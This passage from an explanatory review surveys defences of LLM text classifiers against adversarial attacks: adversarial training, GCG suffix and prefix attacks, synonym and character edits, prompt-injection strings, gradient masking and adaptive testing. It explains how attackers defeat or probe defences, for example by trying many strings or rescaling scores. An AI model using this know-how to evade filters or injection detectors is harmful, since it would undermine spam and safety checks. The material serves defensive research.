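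Abouzaid and colleagues did better with a system that combines three other defences and can refuse to answer. It refused 81% of attacked factual claims and 14% of clean ones, and reached 89% accuracy on the attacked claims it answered. Refusal can be useful if a person can review the rejected texts, but a spam filter has to decide what to do with every email.

### Defences that need no attacked data

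The best methods in the second benchmark change how confident the classifier becomes during training. Label smoothing trains it to give the correct label a probability such as 90% instead of 100%. Temperature scaling divides the classifier's scores by a number, the temperature, before the softmax. Wang and Lin set the temperature to 10 in the fixed version, and their own variant adjusts it according to how uncertain the classifier is about each text. Neither label smoothing nor temperature scaling needs an inner attack, so training takes only about 10% longer.

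Their success may be partly due to the "illusion of robustness", in which extreme confidence hides the effect of edits from the attacker. When a classifier is trained with a temperature of 10, the gap between two scores has to reach 46 instead of 4.6 for a probability of 99%. If the classifier later runs without the temperature, a gap of 46 gives a probability that a computer rounds to exactly 1. If deleting a word reduces the gap to 40, the probability still rounds to 1, so an attacker using TextFooler learns nothing from the deletion. An attacker could recover this information by rescaling the scores, but the standard attacks in the benchmark don't do this.

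Li and colleagues report that SAFER, a defence that classifies many randomly altered copies of a text, was 31.8% accurate on attacked news when it averaged the copies' scores and 78.6% accurate when it counted their votes. The underlying classifier was the same, but small edits seldom changed the votes, so the attack had little to guide it. For this reason, Li and colleagues consider it potentially unfair to compare voting with other defences.

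PURE, the defence that Wang and colleagues propose, changes the classifier's internal vectors. It finds the direction in which the token vectors of a text vary most and removes that component from each of them. If the rows of the matrix $X$ are the token vectors and $v_1$ is this direction, written as a vector of length 1, the step is

$$X \leftarrow X - (Xv_1)v_1^{\top}$$

The idea is that common words dominate this direction and attackers can exploit it, so removing it should make the remaining differences between texts more stable. On film-review sentences, BERT's accuracy under TextFooler rose from 6.3% to 30.4%, compared with 12.6% for PGD. In a separate timing test, training took about 1.2 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning.

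Randomness may explain part of this improvement. PURE estimates the direction with a random method, so the classifier's scores vary slightly from run to run. When an exact calculation replaced the random one, accuracy under attack fell from 30.4% to 24.5%. On a task that compares the meaning of two sentences, it fell from 17.2% to 3.9%, close to the 2.3% of an undefended classifier. Wang and colleagues suggest that unpredictable results make it harder to construct an attack. An attacker could counter this by repeating each query and averaging the scores.

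PURE was also less effective on Qwen2.5, a newer generative model. Accuracy under TextFooler rose only from 5.7% to 9.1%, and accuracy under an attack that mixes word and character edits did not improve. Removing three directions raised accuracy under TextFooler to 13.2%.

Another option is to reject suspicious texts before they reach the classifier. Howe and colleagues tested a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. They tested it against BEAST, an attack that chooses its added tokens from a language model's suggestions. BEAST raised the average perplexity of only 9 of 21 texts. Ordinary texts also differed so much in perplexity that any threshold would have rejected many of them or let many attacks through.

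In each of these comparisons of trained defences, the researchers' own method had the best overall results. The results may still be correct, but researchers have more reason to tune their own defence than to tune its competitors or design an attack that would defeat it.

### Accuracy on clean texts

Adversarial training can make a classifier less accurate on clean texts, because the classifier has to give the same label to texts it would otherwise distinguish. Howe and colleagues found little sign of this, as accuracy on clean texts usually stayed the same or improved over the rounds of training. But they measured it on 500 texts, so they could easily have missed a loss of one or two percentage points.

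Training on embeddings also tends to change clean accuracy very little. In the benchmark by Li and colleagues, PGD and FreeLB raised it slightly on both tasks. Wang and Lin tested PGD, FreeLB and TAVAT on three models and four tasks, and found changes between −1.5 and +1.4 percentage points. Small perturbations of the embeddings can work like other forms of training noise, which make a model less likely to rely on accidental details of its training texts.

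Other methods cause larger drops in accuracy on clean text. ASCC lowered accuracy on clean film reviews by 4.3 points, and adversarial training on single-character edits lowered BERT's by 5.2 points in tests by Abad Rocamora and colleagues. PURE avoids attacked data but still reduced BERT's accuracy on customer reviews from 92.3% to 88.8%. Wang and colleagues attribute this drop to useful information in the direction that PURE removes.

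The kind of edit may explain much of the difference. When an attacker adds gibberish to the end of an email, the classifier can learn to ignore the addition and still use every original word. When an attacker swaps words or letters, the classifier has to become less sensitive to changes in wording or spelling that sometimes matter. A classifier that learns to treat "powerful" and "pompous" alike will resist that swap, but it will also misclassify some unaltered reviews.

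## Why training on a limited set of attacks generalises poorly

A classifier that resists the attacks in its training data may still fail against others. For example, when Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained BERT on one-character attacks, word substitutions still fooled it 95% of the time. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) saw the same pattern in DeBERTa. They attacked it with DeepWordBug, which alters characters, then added the attacked film-review sentences to the training data and retrained it. Its accuracy under DeepWordBug rose from 20.1% to 37.4%, but accuracy under TextFooler, which substitutes words, rose only from 17.8% to 22.4%.

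Several causes could produce this pattern. The training examples may cover too little of the perturbation space, or they may target weaknesses that the model no longer has. The model may learn to recognise a superficial sign of the training attacks that other attacks lack. Or the new attack may be so different that nothing the model learned applies to it. The remedy depends on the cause. If coverage is the problem, more examples would help, but only if they contain different kinds of edits.

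### Few examples from a large space

An adversarial training set contains only a tiny share of the texts an attacker could produce. A GCG attack, for example, has about 10^47 possible suffixes. Yet on several tasks, Howe and colleagues stopped most GCG attacks by training on only 1,000 attacked texts. The test attack searched for new suffixes on new texts, so the models must have learned something that applied to suffixes they had never seen.

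Poor coverage therefore can't be the whole explanation, although it probably matters more for word substitutions than for gibberish suffixes. A classifier can resist most gibberish suffixes by learning one rule, to ignore words unrelated to the rest of the text, but no such rule covers synonyms. A classifier that has learned that "spotless" can praise an actor may still fail to recognise that "relentless" can praise a film.

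Adding more variants of the same texts does not reliably fill these gaps. In the augmentation tests described earlier, the gains levelled off while the training data still lacked most variants of each sentence. Outdated examples may have been part of the reason.

### Examples aimed at earlier weights

An attack finds edits that fool a model with one particular set of weights. Raina and colleagues made their DeepWordBug examples by attacking the original DeBERTa, retrained the model on them, and then ran the attack again on the new weights. The attack still overturned 57% of the correct labels, compared with 77% before retraining. The retrained model was still vulnerable to many character edits that the old examples didn't cover. Ivgi and Berant's comparison favoured searching for new adversarial examples at every training step, which is consistent with this result.

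Outdated examples can't explain every failure. Howe and colleagues attacked the current weights in every round and favoured recent examples, but their models remained vulnerable when the attacker put the added tokens at the start of the text. Repeating the search only adds new examples of the kinds of attack that the search can produce.

### Learning a sign of the attack

In another experiment, Howe and colleagues trained Pythia models on an unguided attack, which adds ten random tokens to the end of a text and draws new ones until the classifier makes a mistake or the attempts run out. When they then tested the models with GCG, its success rate against small models fell from above 95% to below 75%. Larger models benefited less.

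Random tokens reveal little about the specific weaknesses that GCG finds, so the small models probably learned something simpler. Howe and colleagues suspect that just seeing texts with strange endings taught these models a crude way of coping with them, and that larger models needed more sophisticated examples to improve. They did not examine the models' internal workings to confirm this.

A classifier trained on emails with ten gibberish tokens at the end may learn a crude rule, such as flagging strange words. That rule is useful as long as every attack contains strange words. A good synonym swap uses only ordinary words, so training on gibberish is likely to help little against it.

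### Moving the attack within the text

The same study tested how far protection against GCG suffixes extends to other attacks. Models of every size became more resistant to BEAST and were still improving when training ended. Their gain against BEAST was proportional to their gain against GCG, so larger models had no special advantage. This was a fairly easy test, though, because BEAST, like GCG, puts its tokens at the end of the text, and Howe and colleagues ran a weaker version of it than its designers had used.

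A harder test inserted the GCG tokens 90% of the way through the text, which in a 300-word email would leave about 30 words after them. Large Pythia models kept most of their protection, while small ones improved more slowly during training and some stopped improving. The results also depended on the task. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with about 0.5 billion parameters, kept its protection at the new position when it classified spam, but not when it judged which of two answers was less harmful.

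When the tokens came at the start of the text, adversarial training did not reliably protect models of any size. One possible reason is that each token's vector in these models depends only on the tokens before it. A suffix therefore leaves the vectors of the original text unchanged, and the model can learn to ignore the suffix, whereas a prefix can change the vector of every word in the email. Tokens inserted near the end affect only the last few words, which would explain why that attack fell between the other two. Howe and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they ran the prefix attack on only one set of trained models because it takes a lot of compute.

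An attack or position that was not in the training data also shifts the compute comparison in the attacker's favour, because the defender gained even less from each extra unit of compute than against familiar attacks.

### Transfer between kinds of edit

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin compared a wider range of edits in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*. They studied rerankers, reward models and retrievers. A retriever finds passages by comparing each passage's embedding with the search query's embedding.

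An attack on a retriever or reranker succeeds if an edited irrelevant passage ranks first. An attack on a reward model succeeds if an edited answer that people had rejected scores higher than the one they preferred. These models are similar to LLM classifiers, although their tasks are not classification and they output a single score instead of a set of label scores.

For most kinds of attack, the researchers made one small edit to each training text and penalised the model if the edited text scored higher than the original. They added this term to the ordinary loss:

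$$w \cdot \max\bigl(0,\; s(x') - s(x)\bigr)^2$$

Here $s(x)$ is the score of the original text, $s(x')$ is the score of the edited one, and $w$ sets the strength of the training. The term is zero if the edit doesn't raise the score.

The table shows attack success rates, as percentages, for reward models with 3 billion parameters at medium training strength. The numbers in brackets are the average number of edits needed, with each failed attack counted as 512 edits, the most the attacker could make.

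| Trained against | Typos and simple word edits | HotFlip swaps | Masked-model swaps | Added sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 93.3% (98) | 95.3% (94) | 99.3% (49) | 2.33% |
| Typos and simple word edits | 67.0% (256) | 88.0% (176) | 96.0% (71) | 1.79% |
| HotFlip swaps | 73.7% (226) | 68.3% (258) | 97.0% (76) | 2.04% |
| Perturbed embeddings | 89.0% (148) | 92.7% (123) | 98.0% (66) | 1.99% |
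| Added sentences | 85.0% (163) | 92.0% (142) | 97.7% (74) | 0.03% |
| All four | 62.7% (276) | 64.7% (272) | 97.0% (83) | 0.03% |

Training on HotFlip swaps cut their success rate from 95.3% to 68.3%, and it helped almost as much against typos and simple word edits. But swaps proposed by a masked language model still succeeded 97.0% of the time. Both attacks replace tokens, but HotFlip swaps mostly produce nonsense, and training a model to resist nonsense is less useful against words that fit the context.

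Some of the successful masked-model attacks may not be real errors, because the attacker can make hundreds of edits that don't have to preserve meaning. In one example, the query is whether caffeine is a narcotic. After 113 swaps, an irrelevant passage about trees mentions coffee extraction and rats that crave coffee. It is still a poor answer but no longer entirely irrelevant, so a higher score is partly justified. The 97.0% figure is therefore weaker evidence than a similar figure for swaps that people had checked.

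Training against one family of attacks sometimes made another more effective. Training rerankers against added sentences cut that attack's success rate from 21.1% to 0.2%. But HotFlip's success rate rose from 97.9% to 100%, and the average number of edits it needed fell from 62 to 52. Training rerankers on typos slightly raised the success rate of added sentences, from 21.1% to 23.0%.

### Why the number of edits matters

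The success rate alone can hide an improvement. HotFlip fooled the retrievers every time, whatever the training, but the average number of edits it needed rose from 16 to 18 after HotFlip training and to 24 after training on all four kinds of attack. Training therefore made the attack harder, though it remained fairly easy.

Measured by edit count, HotFlip training also gave some protection against the masked-model swaps. The average for the reward models rose from 49 to 76 after the training, partly because more attacks failed and each failure was counted as 512 edits. Without the failures, the averages are about 45 and 63, so the successful attacks needed roughly 40% more edits.

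An attack's success rate also depends on how many edits the attacker is allowed. Suppose every attack needs 100 edits before adversarial training and 200 after it. With a limit of 150 edits, training cuts the success rate from 100% to zero and looks like a perfect defence, but with a limit of 300, the rate stays at 100% and the same training looks useless.

Tamber and colleagues found a similar effect when they attacked two retrievers with typos and simple word edits. One had no adversarial training, while the other had trained on these edits at high strength:

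| Search | Most texts scored per attack | Success, no adversarial training | Success, trained on these edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 128 edits, 64 candidates per edit | 8,192 | 72.2% | 9.3% |
| Up to 512 edits, 256 candidates per edit | 131,072 | 99.7% | 78.0% |

More than three quarters of the attacks succeed when the search tries 16 times as many candidates, although the training looks like a near-complete defence against the weaker search. For a short message, 512 edits would far exceed any reasonable budget, so the lower figure still has some meaning. But a low success rate is weak evidence of a good defence unless the researchers also show that a stronger search would not raise it much.

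### A test with families kept out of the defence

In *Antares-Smaug*, Khan and P (2026) built defences without using some families of attack, which they kept only for testing. They applied 81 kinds of edit to 566 texts to attack Laya, an open model with 421 million parameters. Laya takes a text, a question and a list of named options, and returns a probability for each option.

Most of these edits add text instead of replacing words. Some append a sentence telling the model which option to choose (prompt injection), while others add irrelevant filler or alter characters. The developers of the defences could use four families of attack: injected instructions, leaked labels (the name of an option written into the text), character noise and filler. The held-out attacks included instructions in new wording, imitations of a model's own reply, claims that a reviewer had confirmed the answer, and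 Unicode tricks that were not part of the character noise.

Khan and P tested several defences on this split. One was a set of rules that removed invisible characters, converted look-alike letters and deleted sentences with typical injection phrases. They recorded a digital fingerprint of the code before they had any held-out results, which shows they didn't adjust it later. Another defence was adversarial fine-tuning, in which they added 761 attacked texts to a training set of 2,818. They compared the resulting model with a control model whose 761 extra texts were unaltered copies.

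The table gives the share of correctly classified texts on which the attack succeeded. The starting rates differ slightly because the cleaning rules protected an earlier fine-tuned model, not the control model.

| Attack | Before cleaning | After cleaning | Control model | After adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected instructions and leaked labels, known to the defence | 22.9% | 6.5% | 20.0% | 0.4% |
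| Injected sentences, held out | 36.8% | 27.0% | 33.4% | 3.4% |
| Unicode tricks, held out | 34.9% | 23.7% | about 35% | about 32% |

The cleaning rules removed 72% of the successful attacks that they were written for, but only 27% of those that used new sentences. A second set of rules, written with the whole list of attacks in mind, did much better on the held-out families, reducing the success rate of the new sentences to 15.5% and that of the Unicode tricks to 1.5%. Much of the difference between the two sets therefore came from knowledge of the attacks when the rules were written.

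Fine-tuning generalised far better to new sentences than to new character edits. On new sentences, attack success fell from 33% to 3%. For new character edits, Khan and P report a fall from 25% to 20% in their summary, but that figure averages the results for Unicode tricks and held-out filler text. For the Unicode tricks alone, attack success fell by only 3 percentage points.

### What carried over to new sentences

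Further tests suggest why the protection against injected sentences carried over so well to new wordings. An instruction that named no option moved the original Laya model to the attacker's choice only 5.2% of the time. A sentence saying that the answer was definitely *not* a certain option moved the model to that option 31.9% of the time. Most of the effect therefore came from the option's name, which every injected sentence contained. A model that learns to give less weight to names in added sentences will resist the new wordings too.

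The results for models trained on a single attack family fit this explanation. Training on leaked labels cut the success of injected instructions by 19.3 points, as much as it cut the success of leaked labels themselves. Training on filler text cut the success of the held-out sentences by 15.8 points, even though the filler contained no instructions. That model may have learned to give less weight to any text that doesn't belong with the rest. In both cases, the model probably learned a sign of the attack that the held-out sentences happened to share.

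Character edits contain no option name for the model to learn to discount. Khan and P found that the damage from these edits closely followed the growth in the number of tokens, with a rank correlation of 0.96 for the earlier fine-tuned model. Inserting an invisible zero-width space after every character turned 72% of that model's correct answers into wrong ones. Training on character noise cut the success rate of the same noise by only 5.8 points and that of the Unicode tricks by 3.7. The unfamiliarity of the held-out edits is therefore only part of the difficulty. The model also learned little from the character edits it did see, perhaps because 761 examples are too few to teach it to read fragmented words.

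A detector based on option names had the same weakness. Khan and P deleted every option name from a text and measured how much the model's answer shifted. On a scale where 1 means perfect separation of successful attacks from unaltered texts and 0.5 means chance, the detector scored 0.95 on held-out sentence attacks but 0.46 on held-out Unicode tricks and filler. At the same threshold, false alarms rose from 5% of unaltered texts during development to 8% when the options or the language changed.

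### An attacker who can try several strings

An average over fixed strings can make a defence look safer than it is, because an attacker can try one string after another on the same text. Khan and P simulated this by counting an attack as successful if any of 34 held-out strings worked. The table shows how the success rate grows with the number of strings:

| Defence | Average string | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 34 |
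|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (earlier fine-tuned model) | 23.2% | 53.9% | 65.3% | 87.0% |
| Cleaning rules based on known attacks | 18.1% | 48.6% | 60.1% | 84.2% |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | 5.3% | 15.0% | 26.2% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial fine-tuning and the broader cleaning rules | 2.8% | 9.5% | 14.7% | 34.6% |

Adversarial fine-tuning seems to stop almost every attack when the attacker tries one string, but an attacker who tries 34 succeeds on more than half the texts. If each string had an independent 5.3% chance of working, at least one would work on about 84% of texts. The actual rate is lower because the strings tend to work on the same texts, and none of them works on some texts.

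The cleaning rules lose nearly all their value in this comparison, since 84.2% is close to the 87.0% without any defence. Fine-tuning still protects a substantial share of texts. An attacker would also need up to 34 queries per text and a way to see the result, which a spammer may not have.

This study is a preprint, and its absolute figures may not apply to real traffic. A language model wrote all 566 texts and their labels, although a second model agreed with 94% to 99% of the labels in the larger test sets the texts came from. All the attacked models were versions of Laya, which uses a single architecture, and Khan and P trained each adversarially fine-tuned model only once. They wrote the held-out attacks themselves, and wrote most families as five or fewer templates. None of the attacks used gradients or swapped synonyms, so we can't tell from the results how well fine-tuning on a few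 word substitutions would protect against others. The contrast between sentences and character edits is large enough to be more reliable than the individual percentages.

*PromptSleuth* (Wang, Zhang and Gu, 2025) reports a similar problem with defences against prompt injection. The defences did well on the benchmarks they were designed for but showed clear weaknesses on a broader one.

### False robustness from extreme confidence

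A defence can also appear to generalise when it has only made the search for adversarial examples harder. Raina and colleagues showed this by changing only the temperature of a trained DeBERTa classifier, the number that divides its scores before the softmax. Dividing every score by the same positive number leaves the highest score highest, so the classifier gives every text, including every adversarial example, the same label as before, and its true robustness can't change.

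Using a very low temperature raised measured accuracy under TextFooler from 17.8% to 54.4%, and under DeepWordBug from 20.1% to 65.6%. Accuracy on clean text stayed at 89.0%, because changing the temperature does not change which class the model predicts.

The attacks failed because the probabilities no longer told them which edits helped. With two labels, let $g$ be the gap between their scores, $p$ the probability of the higher-scoring label and $T$ the temperature. A small change in the gap then changes the probability at the rate

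$$\frac{dp}{dg} = \frac{p(1-p)}{T}$$

At a gap of 4.6, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 reduces this rate from about 0.01 to about 10^-19, so the effect of a small edit disappears when the computer rounds the result. The gradient of the probability with respect to the embeddings shrinks by the same factor, so a white-box attack that relies on it gets no useful direction. Researchers call this gradient masking, or obfuscated gradients.

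Developers can cause this effect unintentionally. Raina and colleagues traced one case to gradient normalisation, a step that rescales gradients during training. It raised the average confidence of an ordinary DeBERTa classifier from 97.1% to almost 100%. The classifier's accuracy under TextFooler then rose to 47.2%, although it had never trained on attacked text. With PGD training, which perturbs embeddings, the same step raised accuracy from 19.9% to 58.0%. Anyone who compared only the two PGD figures might conclude that the new version was about three times as good.

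Testers can expose the illusion by resetting the temperature before the attack. Raina and colleagues report that ordinary calibration, which adjusts the temperature until the model's confidence matches its accuracy, removed most of the apparent gain. Choosing the temperature to help the attacker removed almost all of it. They therefore recommend adjusting the temperature in every robustness test. They also found that training at a higher temperature gave some genuine robustness, so the good results for temperature scaling in Wang and Lin's benchmark may be partly real.

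### Why defences need adaptive tests

Resetting the temperature is a simple adaptive attack because it targets the specific way the defence hinders the search. Research on images showed the need for such tests much earlier. Khan and P recount that in 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and that in 2018 Anish Athalye and others circumvented six of nine defences. In 2020, Florian Tramèr and others broke thirteen published defences whose designers had already tested them with adaptive attacks, which shows that a designer's own test can be too weak.

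Testing an adversarially trained classifier requires, at minimum, running the attack search again on the new weights. Texts from earlier attacks are a poor test because the training may have removed exactly the weaknesses they exploit. An adaptive attacker would then try what the training left out, such as prefixes if the developers used suffixes, or synonyms if they used character noise. The search should continue until extra effort finds few new errors. Even then, the attacker may have missed an attack that would work.

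### How far broader training helps

Despite these failures, protection often extends beyond the exact attacks used in training. Khan and P found that training on injected instructions cut the success rate of those instructions by 22.1 points, and that of five held-out families of added text by an average of 21.9 points. Before their experiments, they had predicted that training on one family would help against other families less than 40% as much as against its own. The GCG and BEAST results also show transfer, as does HotFlip training that protects against typos. In each case, the new attack resembled the old one in a way that the model could learn.

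Stronger training can extend this protection. At the highest strength that Tamber and colleagues tried, HotFlip training reduced the success rate of HotFlip swaps on reward models to 42.0% and of typos and simple word edits to 30.3%. Even the success rate of masked-model swaps fell to 89.7%, and these swaps needed an average of 140 edits. The models' average accuracy on two benchmarks of people's preferences was 62.8%, only slightly below the 63.3% without adversarial training.

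Training on several kinds of attack generally gave the broadest protection. At medium training strength, the reward models trained on all four kinds were the hardest to fool with typos and HotFlip swaps, and they almost never scored an answer higher when an unrelated sentence was added. Training on a single kind sometimes gave better protection against that kind. For example, the reranker trained on HotFlip swaps resisted them better than the one trained on the mixture. Khan and P found that training on a mixture of all four kinds did no better against held-out sentences than training on injected instructions alone, with a reduction of 30.0 points for both, but of the two, only the mixture protected against new filler text.

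Reinforcement learning is a different kind of test, because the language model being trained acts as an adaptive attacker when it finds answers that the reward model overrates. Tamber and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model separately with an ordinary reward model and with one trained on the mixture of attacks at medium strength. They tried two limits on how far the Llama model could drift from its original behaviour. Under the weaker limit, another language model rated the answers produced with the adversarially trained reward model better in 46.3% of comparisons, and those produced with the ordinary one better in 42.6%. The advantage was small but statistically significant, and the Llama model had not been limited to the kinds of edit that the reward model had been trained on.

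## Training on continuous perturbations instead of text

An inner attack on real text has to run the classifier on many candidate edits, because a gradient step from one word's embedding seldom ends at another's. Developers can avoid this search by training on the vectors where the gradient steps end, whether or not any text produces them. They add a small change, or perturbation, to the embeddings of a training text, adjust it in a few gradient steps to raise the loss, and train the model to give the correct label anyway. This takes much less computation, but attackers can submit only text, so the model trains on inputs it will never receive in use. The method helps only if resistance to these artificial inputs carries over to real edits.

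### One step in two dimensions

Let $E$ be the embeddings of a text and $\delta$ the perturbation. The usual search method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the step

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_\varepsilon\left(\delta + \alpha\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert_2}\right), \qquad g = \nabla_\delta L(\theta, E+\delta, y)$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the loss, $\alpha$ is the step size and $\varepsilon$ is the maximum length of the perturbation $\delta$. The projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ leaves $\delta$ unchanged if its length is at most $\varepsilon$ and otherwise shortens it to $\varepsilon$. The perturbed embeddings therefore stay within a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around the original embeddings.

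In the earlier example with two-number embeddings, "perfect" is at (0.2, 0.5), "spotless" is at (0.6, 0.1) and the gradient is (3, −1). With a step size of 0.4, the first step is (0.38, −0.13). If the radius is 0.3, this step is too long, so the projection shortens it to (0.28, −0.09). The new vector is (0.48, 0.41), which is 0.30 from "perfect" and 0.33 from "spotless", so it is not the embedding of either word.

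After several such steps, usually five to ten, the developer updates the weights to reduce

$$L(\theta, E, y) + \lambda\, L(\theta, E+\delta, y)$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the perturbed version counts compared with the clean one.

The example also shows why the radius is hard to choose. "Spotless" is 0.57 from "perfect", so a ball of radius 0.3 excludes this swap. A ball of radius 0.57 includes it, but also includes vectors as far away in every other direction, such as (−0.2, 0.9). By the gradient estimate, the worst point in the larger ball raises the loss by 1.8, while "spotless" raises it by 1.6. Training with the larger ball would therefore require the model to resist a stronger attack than any real swap in the example.

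### From balls to convex hulls

Takeru Miyato, Andrew Dai and Ian Goodfellow brought this kind of training to text classification in 2017, limiting the perturbation to a ball around the embeddings of the whole text. FreeLB, which Chen Zhu and others published in 2020, also uses a ball, but trains the weights on the gradients from every step of the search instead of only the last. Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik note in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) that researchers used these methods mainly to improve accuracy on ordinary text. That may be partly why the methods perform so unevenly on robustness benchmarks.

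Other researchers tried to fit the region to the words an attacker could use. In 2019, two groups enclosed each word's synonyms in the smallest box with sides parallel to the axes. A box makes it easy to calculate guaranteed bounds on the classifier's scores, but Dong and colleagues point out that the unnecessary space inside it can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. They used the convex hull instead, the smallest convex region that contains all the synonyms. For a word with the substitution set $s_1, \dots, s_T$, the hull consists of all the mixtures

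$$\hat v = \sum_{j=1}^{T} w_j\, v(s_j), \qquad w_j \ge 0, \quad \sum_{j=1}^{T} w_j = 1$$

where $v(s_j)$ is the embedding of the $j$-th word. Putting all the weight on one word gives exactly that word's embedding, so the hull contains every allowed swap.

Suppose "flawless" is at (0.1, 0.2). The hull of the three words is then a triangle with an area of 0.08, and the smallest box containing them has an area of 0.20. A ball around "perfect" that reaches "spotless" has an area of 1.0. The difference is much larger in a real model, because the hull of six words has at most five dimensions and a ball around a BERT embedding has 768.

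Most points in the hull still aren't words, including the equal mixture of "perfect" and "spotless" at (0.4, 0.3). Dong and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty from the attacker's objective, proportional to the entropy of the weights, $-\sum_j w_j \log w_j$. The entropy is zero when all the weight is on one word and 0.69 for the equal mixture, so the penalty steers the search towards points near real words. In one set of tests, the penalty raised accuracy under the PWWS attack from 61.6% to 75.7%, and accuracy on clean text also rose slightly.

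The search needs no projection, because a softmax turns any list of numbers into valid weights. Training also changes the embeddings of every synonym in the mixture. When Dong and colleagues put embeddings trained this way into an otherwise ordinary recurrent network, its accuracy under attack was 73.4%, compared with 7.9% for the undefended network.

They compared the regions on small classifiers. The table gives accuracy under the genetic attack:

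| Training | Film reviews, recurrent network | Textual entailment, bag-of-words network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.0% | 28.8% |
| Ball | 20.1% | 35.0% |
| Box around the synonyms | 64.7% | 75.0% |
| Real words chosen with the gradient estimate | 72.5% | 65.6% |
| Convex hull, with the entropy penalty | 79.0% | 76.3% |

The ball does far worse than the other regions, but it is the only one that doesn't use a synonym list. Much of the hull's advantage may come from the defender knowing which words the attacker can choose. ASCC, the defence based on this hull, did much worse on BERT in the benchmark described earlier, where its synonym list differed from the attacker's.

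Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble, which Yi Zhou and others first released in 2020, uses the same hull but trains on points drawn from it at random. Like ASCC, it needs a substitution set for every word, so it suits synonym swaps but not attacks that can insert any token.

### Perturbing large language models

In 2024, Sophie Xhonneux and others applied embedding perturbations to large generative models, an approach now known as continuous adversarial training. These models have no fixed set of labels, so the developer perturbs the embeddings of a harmful request to make a harmful answer more likely, then trains the model to refuse despite the perturbation. Training also includes ordinary requests to keep the model useful.

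Stephen Casper et al. and Abhay Sheshadri et al. described latent adversarial training the same year. It instead perturbs the hidden states, which are the vectors the model has computed for each token after some of its layers. If $H_l(x)$ contains the hidden states of text $x$ after layer $l$, the inner attack looks for a perturbation of $H_l(x)$ within the radius and runs only the remaining layers. By then, each vector also contains information from other tokens, so a small change may correspond to a change in meaning and not only to a different word.

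### Results on LLM classifiers

Both methods can protect a classifier if the loss measures wrong labels instead of harmful answers. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, tested them on three language models with trained classification heads. They compared them with the text-based training of Howe and colleagues, which uses GCG to find harmful suffixes. The table gives GCG's success rate on film reviews when it adds ten tokens to the end:

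| Training | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | Pythia, 1.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 97% | 99% | 97% |
| Text with GCG suffixes | 58% | 35% | 19% |
| Perturbed embeddings | 8% | 35% | 19% |
| Perturbed hidden states | 2% | 10% | 14% |
| Perturbed hidden states, cheaper version | 15% | 26% | 33% |

Perturbing hidden states gave the best protection on all three models and took less computation than searching for adversarial text. On the Llama model, each training step took about 167 trillion arithmetic operations, compared with 3,750 trillion for text-based training. On the two smaller models, text-based training took five to six times as much computation as perturbing hidden states.

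However, the setup of the comparison favours the hidden-state method. That method perturbed only the last 20 tokens of each text, close to where the test attack puts its suffix, and He and colleagues report results for the best combination of layer and radius they found. The text-based training ran for only four to seven rounds, and they acknowledge that more rounds might have improved it. The test used only ten GCG steps, so a stronger search could find more errors, and only 100 texts, so differences of a few percentage points may be due to chance.

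### Reducing the cost of the inner attack

Even without a search for text, the inner attack takes most of the computation. With eight PGD steps, He and colleagues estimate its share at about two-thirds. They reduce this share by running the attack on a smaller copy of the classifier and applying the resulting perturbation to the full one. The copy omits a quarter of the neurons in the feed-forward blocks, which hold about two-thirds of the model's parameters.

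The choice of neurons matters a great deal. He and colleagues multiply each neuron's activation by the gradient of the loss with respect to that activation, and remove the neurons with the smallest products. With Pythia on film reviews, this raised GCG's success rate from 26% to 33%. When they removed the same number of neurons at random, the rate was 95%, so training on perturbations from that copy gave the full model almost no protection. Removing half of the neurons was also too much, with a rate of 89% even under the better selection rule.

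To make the weight updates cheaper, they freeze the model and train only a small correction to its hidden states:

$$h \leftarrow h + R^{\top}(Wh + b - Rh)$$

The 64 rows of $R$ are directions in the space of hidden states. $Rh$ gives the current position of the vector $h$ along these directions, and $Wh + b$ gives the new position. The rest of $h$ stays the same. In the Llama model, whose hidden states have 4,096 numbers each, the correction has about 524,000 trainable parameters, compared with the model's 8 billion.

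Correcting only the last token's vector is not enough, even though the classification head reads only that vector. Later layers mix information from earlier tokens into it, including the effect of the attack. When He and colleagues extended the correction from the last token to the last 20, GCG's success rate on Pythia fell from 61% to 26%.

The two changes reduced the operations per training step by 29.6% on average across the three models, with 0.0118% of the parameters trained. The reduction ranged from 16% on Llama to 41% on Qwen2.5. GCG succeeded two to seven times as often as after full hidden-state training, though He and colleagues describe the loss of robustness as moderate. Random suffixes succeeded against the Qwen2.5 model on 38% of texts, up from 6%. The modified version also needed 57% to 74% less peak graphics memory, which may matter more to a developer who could not otherwise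 train the model.

### When the perturbation does not resemble the attack

The ranking changed on other tasks, and text-based training did better. With Pythia on spam, GCG succeeded on 29% of texts after hidden-state training and 11% after text-based training. On the task of checking whether two passwords match, the rates were 88% and 4%, compared with 92% with no defence.

He and colleagues attribute the password result to the short inputs, which are 12 to 20 tokens long. Ten added tokens are a small part of a film review but can make up almost half of an attacked password prompt. They conclude that training on hidden states transfers poorly to suffixes about as long as the text.

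Another likely cause is that a perturbation changes the vectors at existing positions but can't add positions. Appending ten tokens adds ten vectors to the input, and a typo that splits a token also adds vectors. A ball around the original embeddings, however large, contains no text with a different number of tokens. Single-word swaps usually fit the method better, but even they may lie outside the ball. This could explain why training on perturbed embeddings gave the reward models of Tamber and colleagues little protection against HotFlip swaps.

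The evidence from a different kind of classifier is more favourable. Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik trained a detector that checks documents sentence by sentence and removes instructions planted to mislead an AI agent. A frozen language model turns each sentence into a vector that also reflects the user's request and the surrounding text, and a small network labels the vector as malicious or benign.

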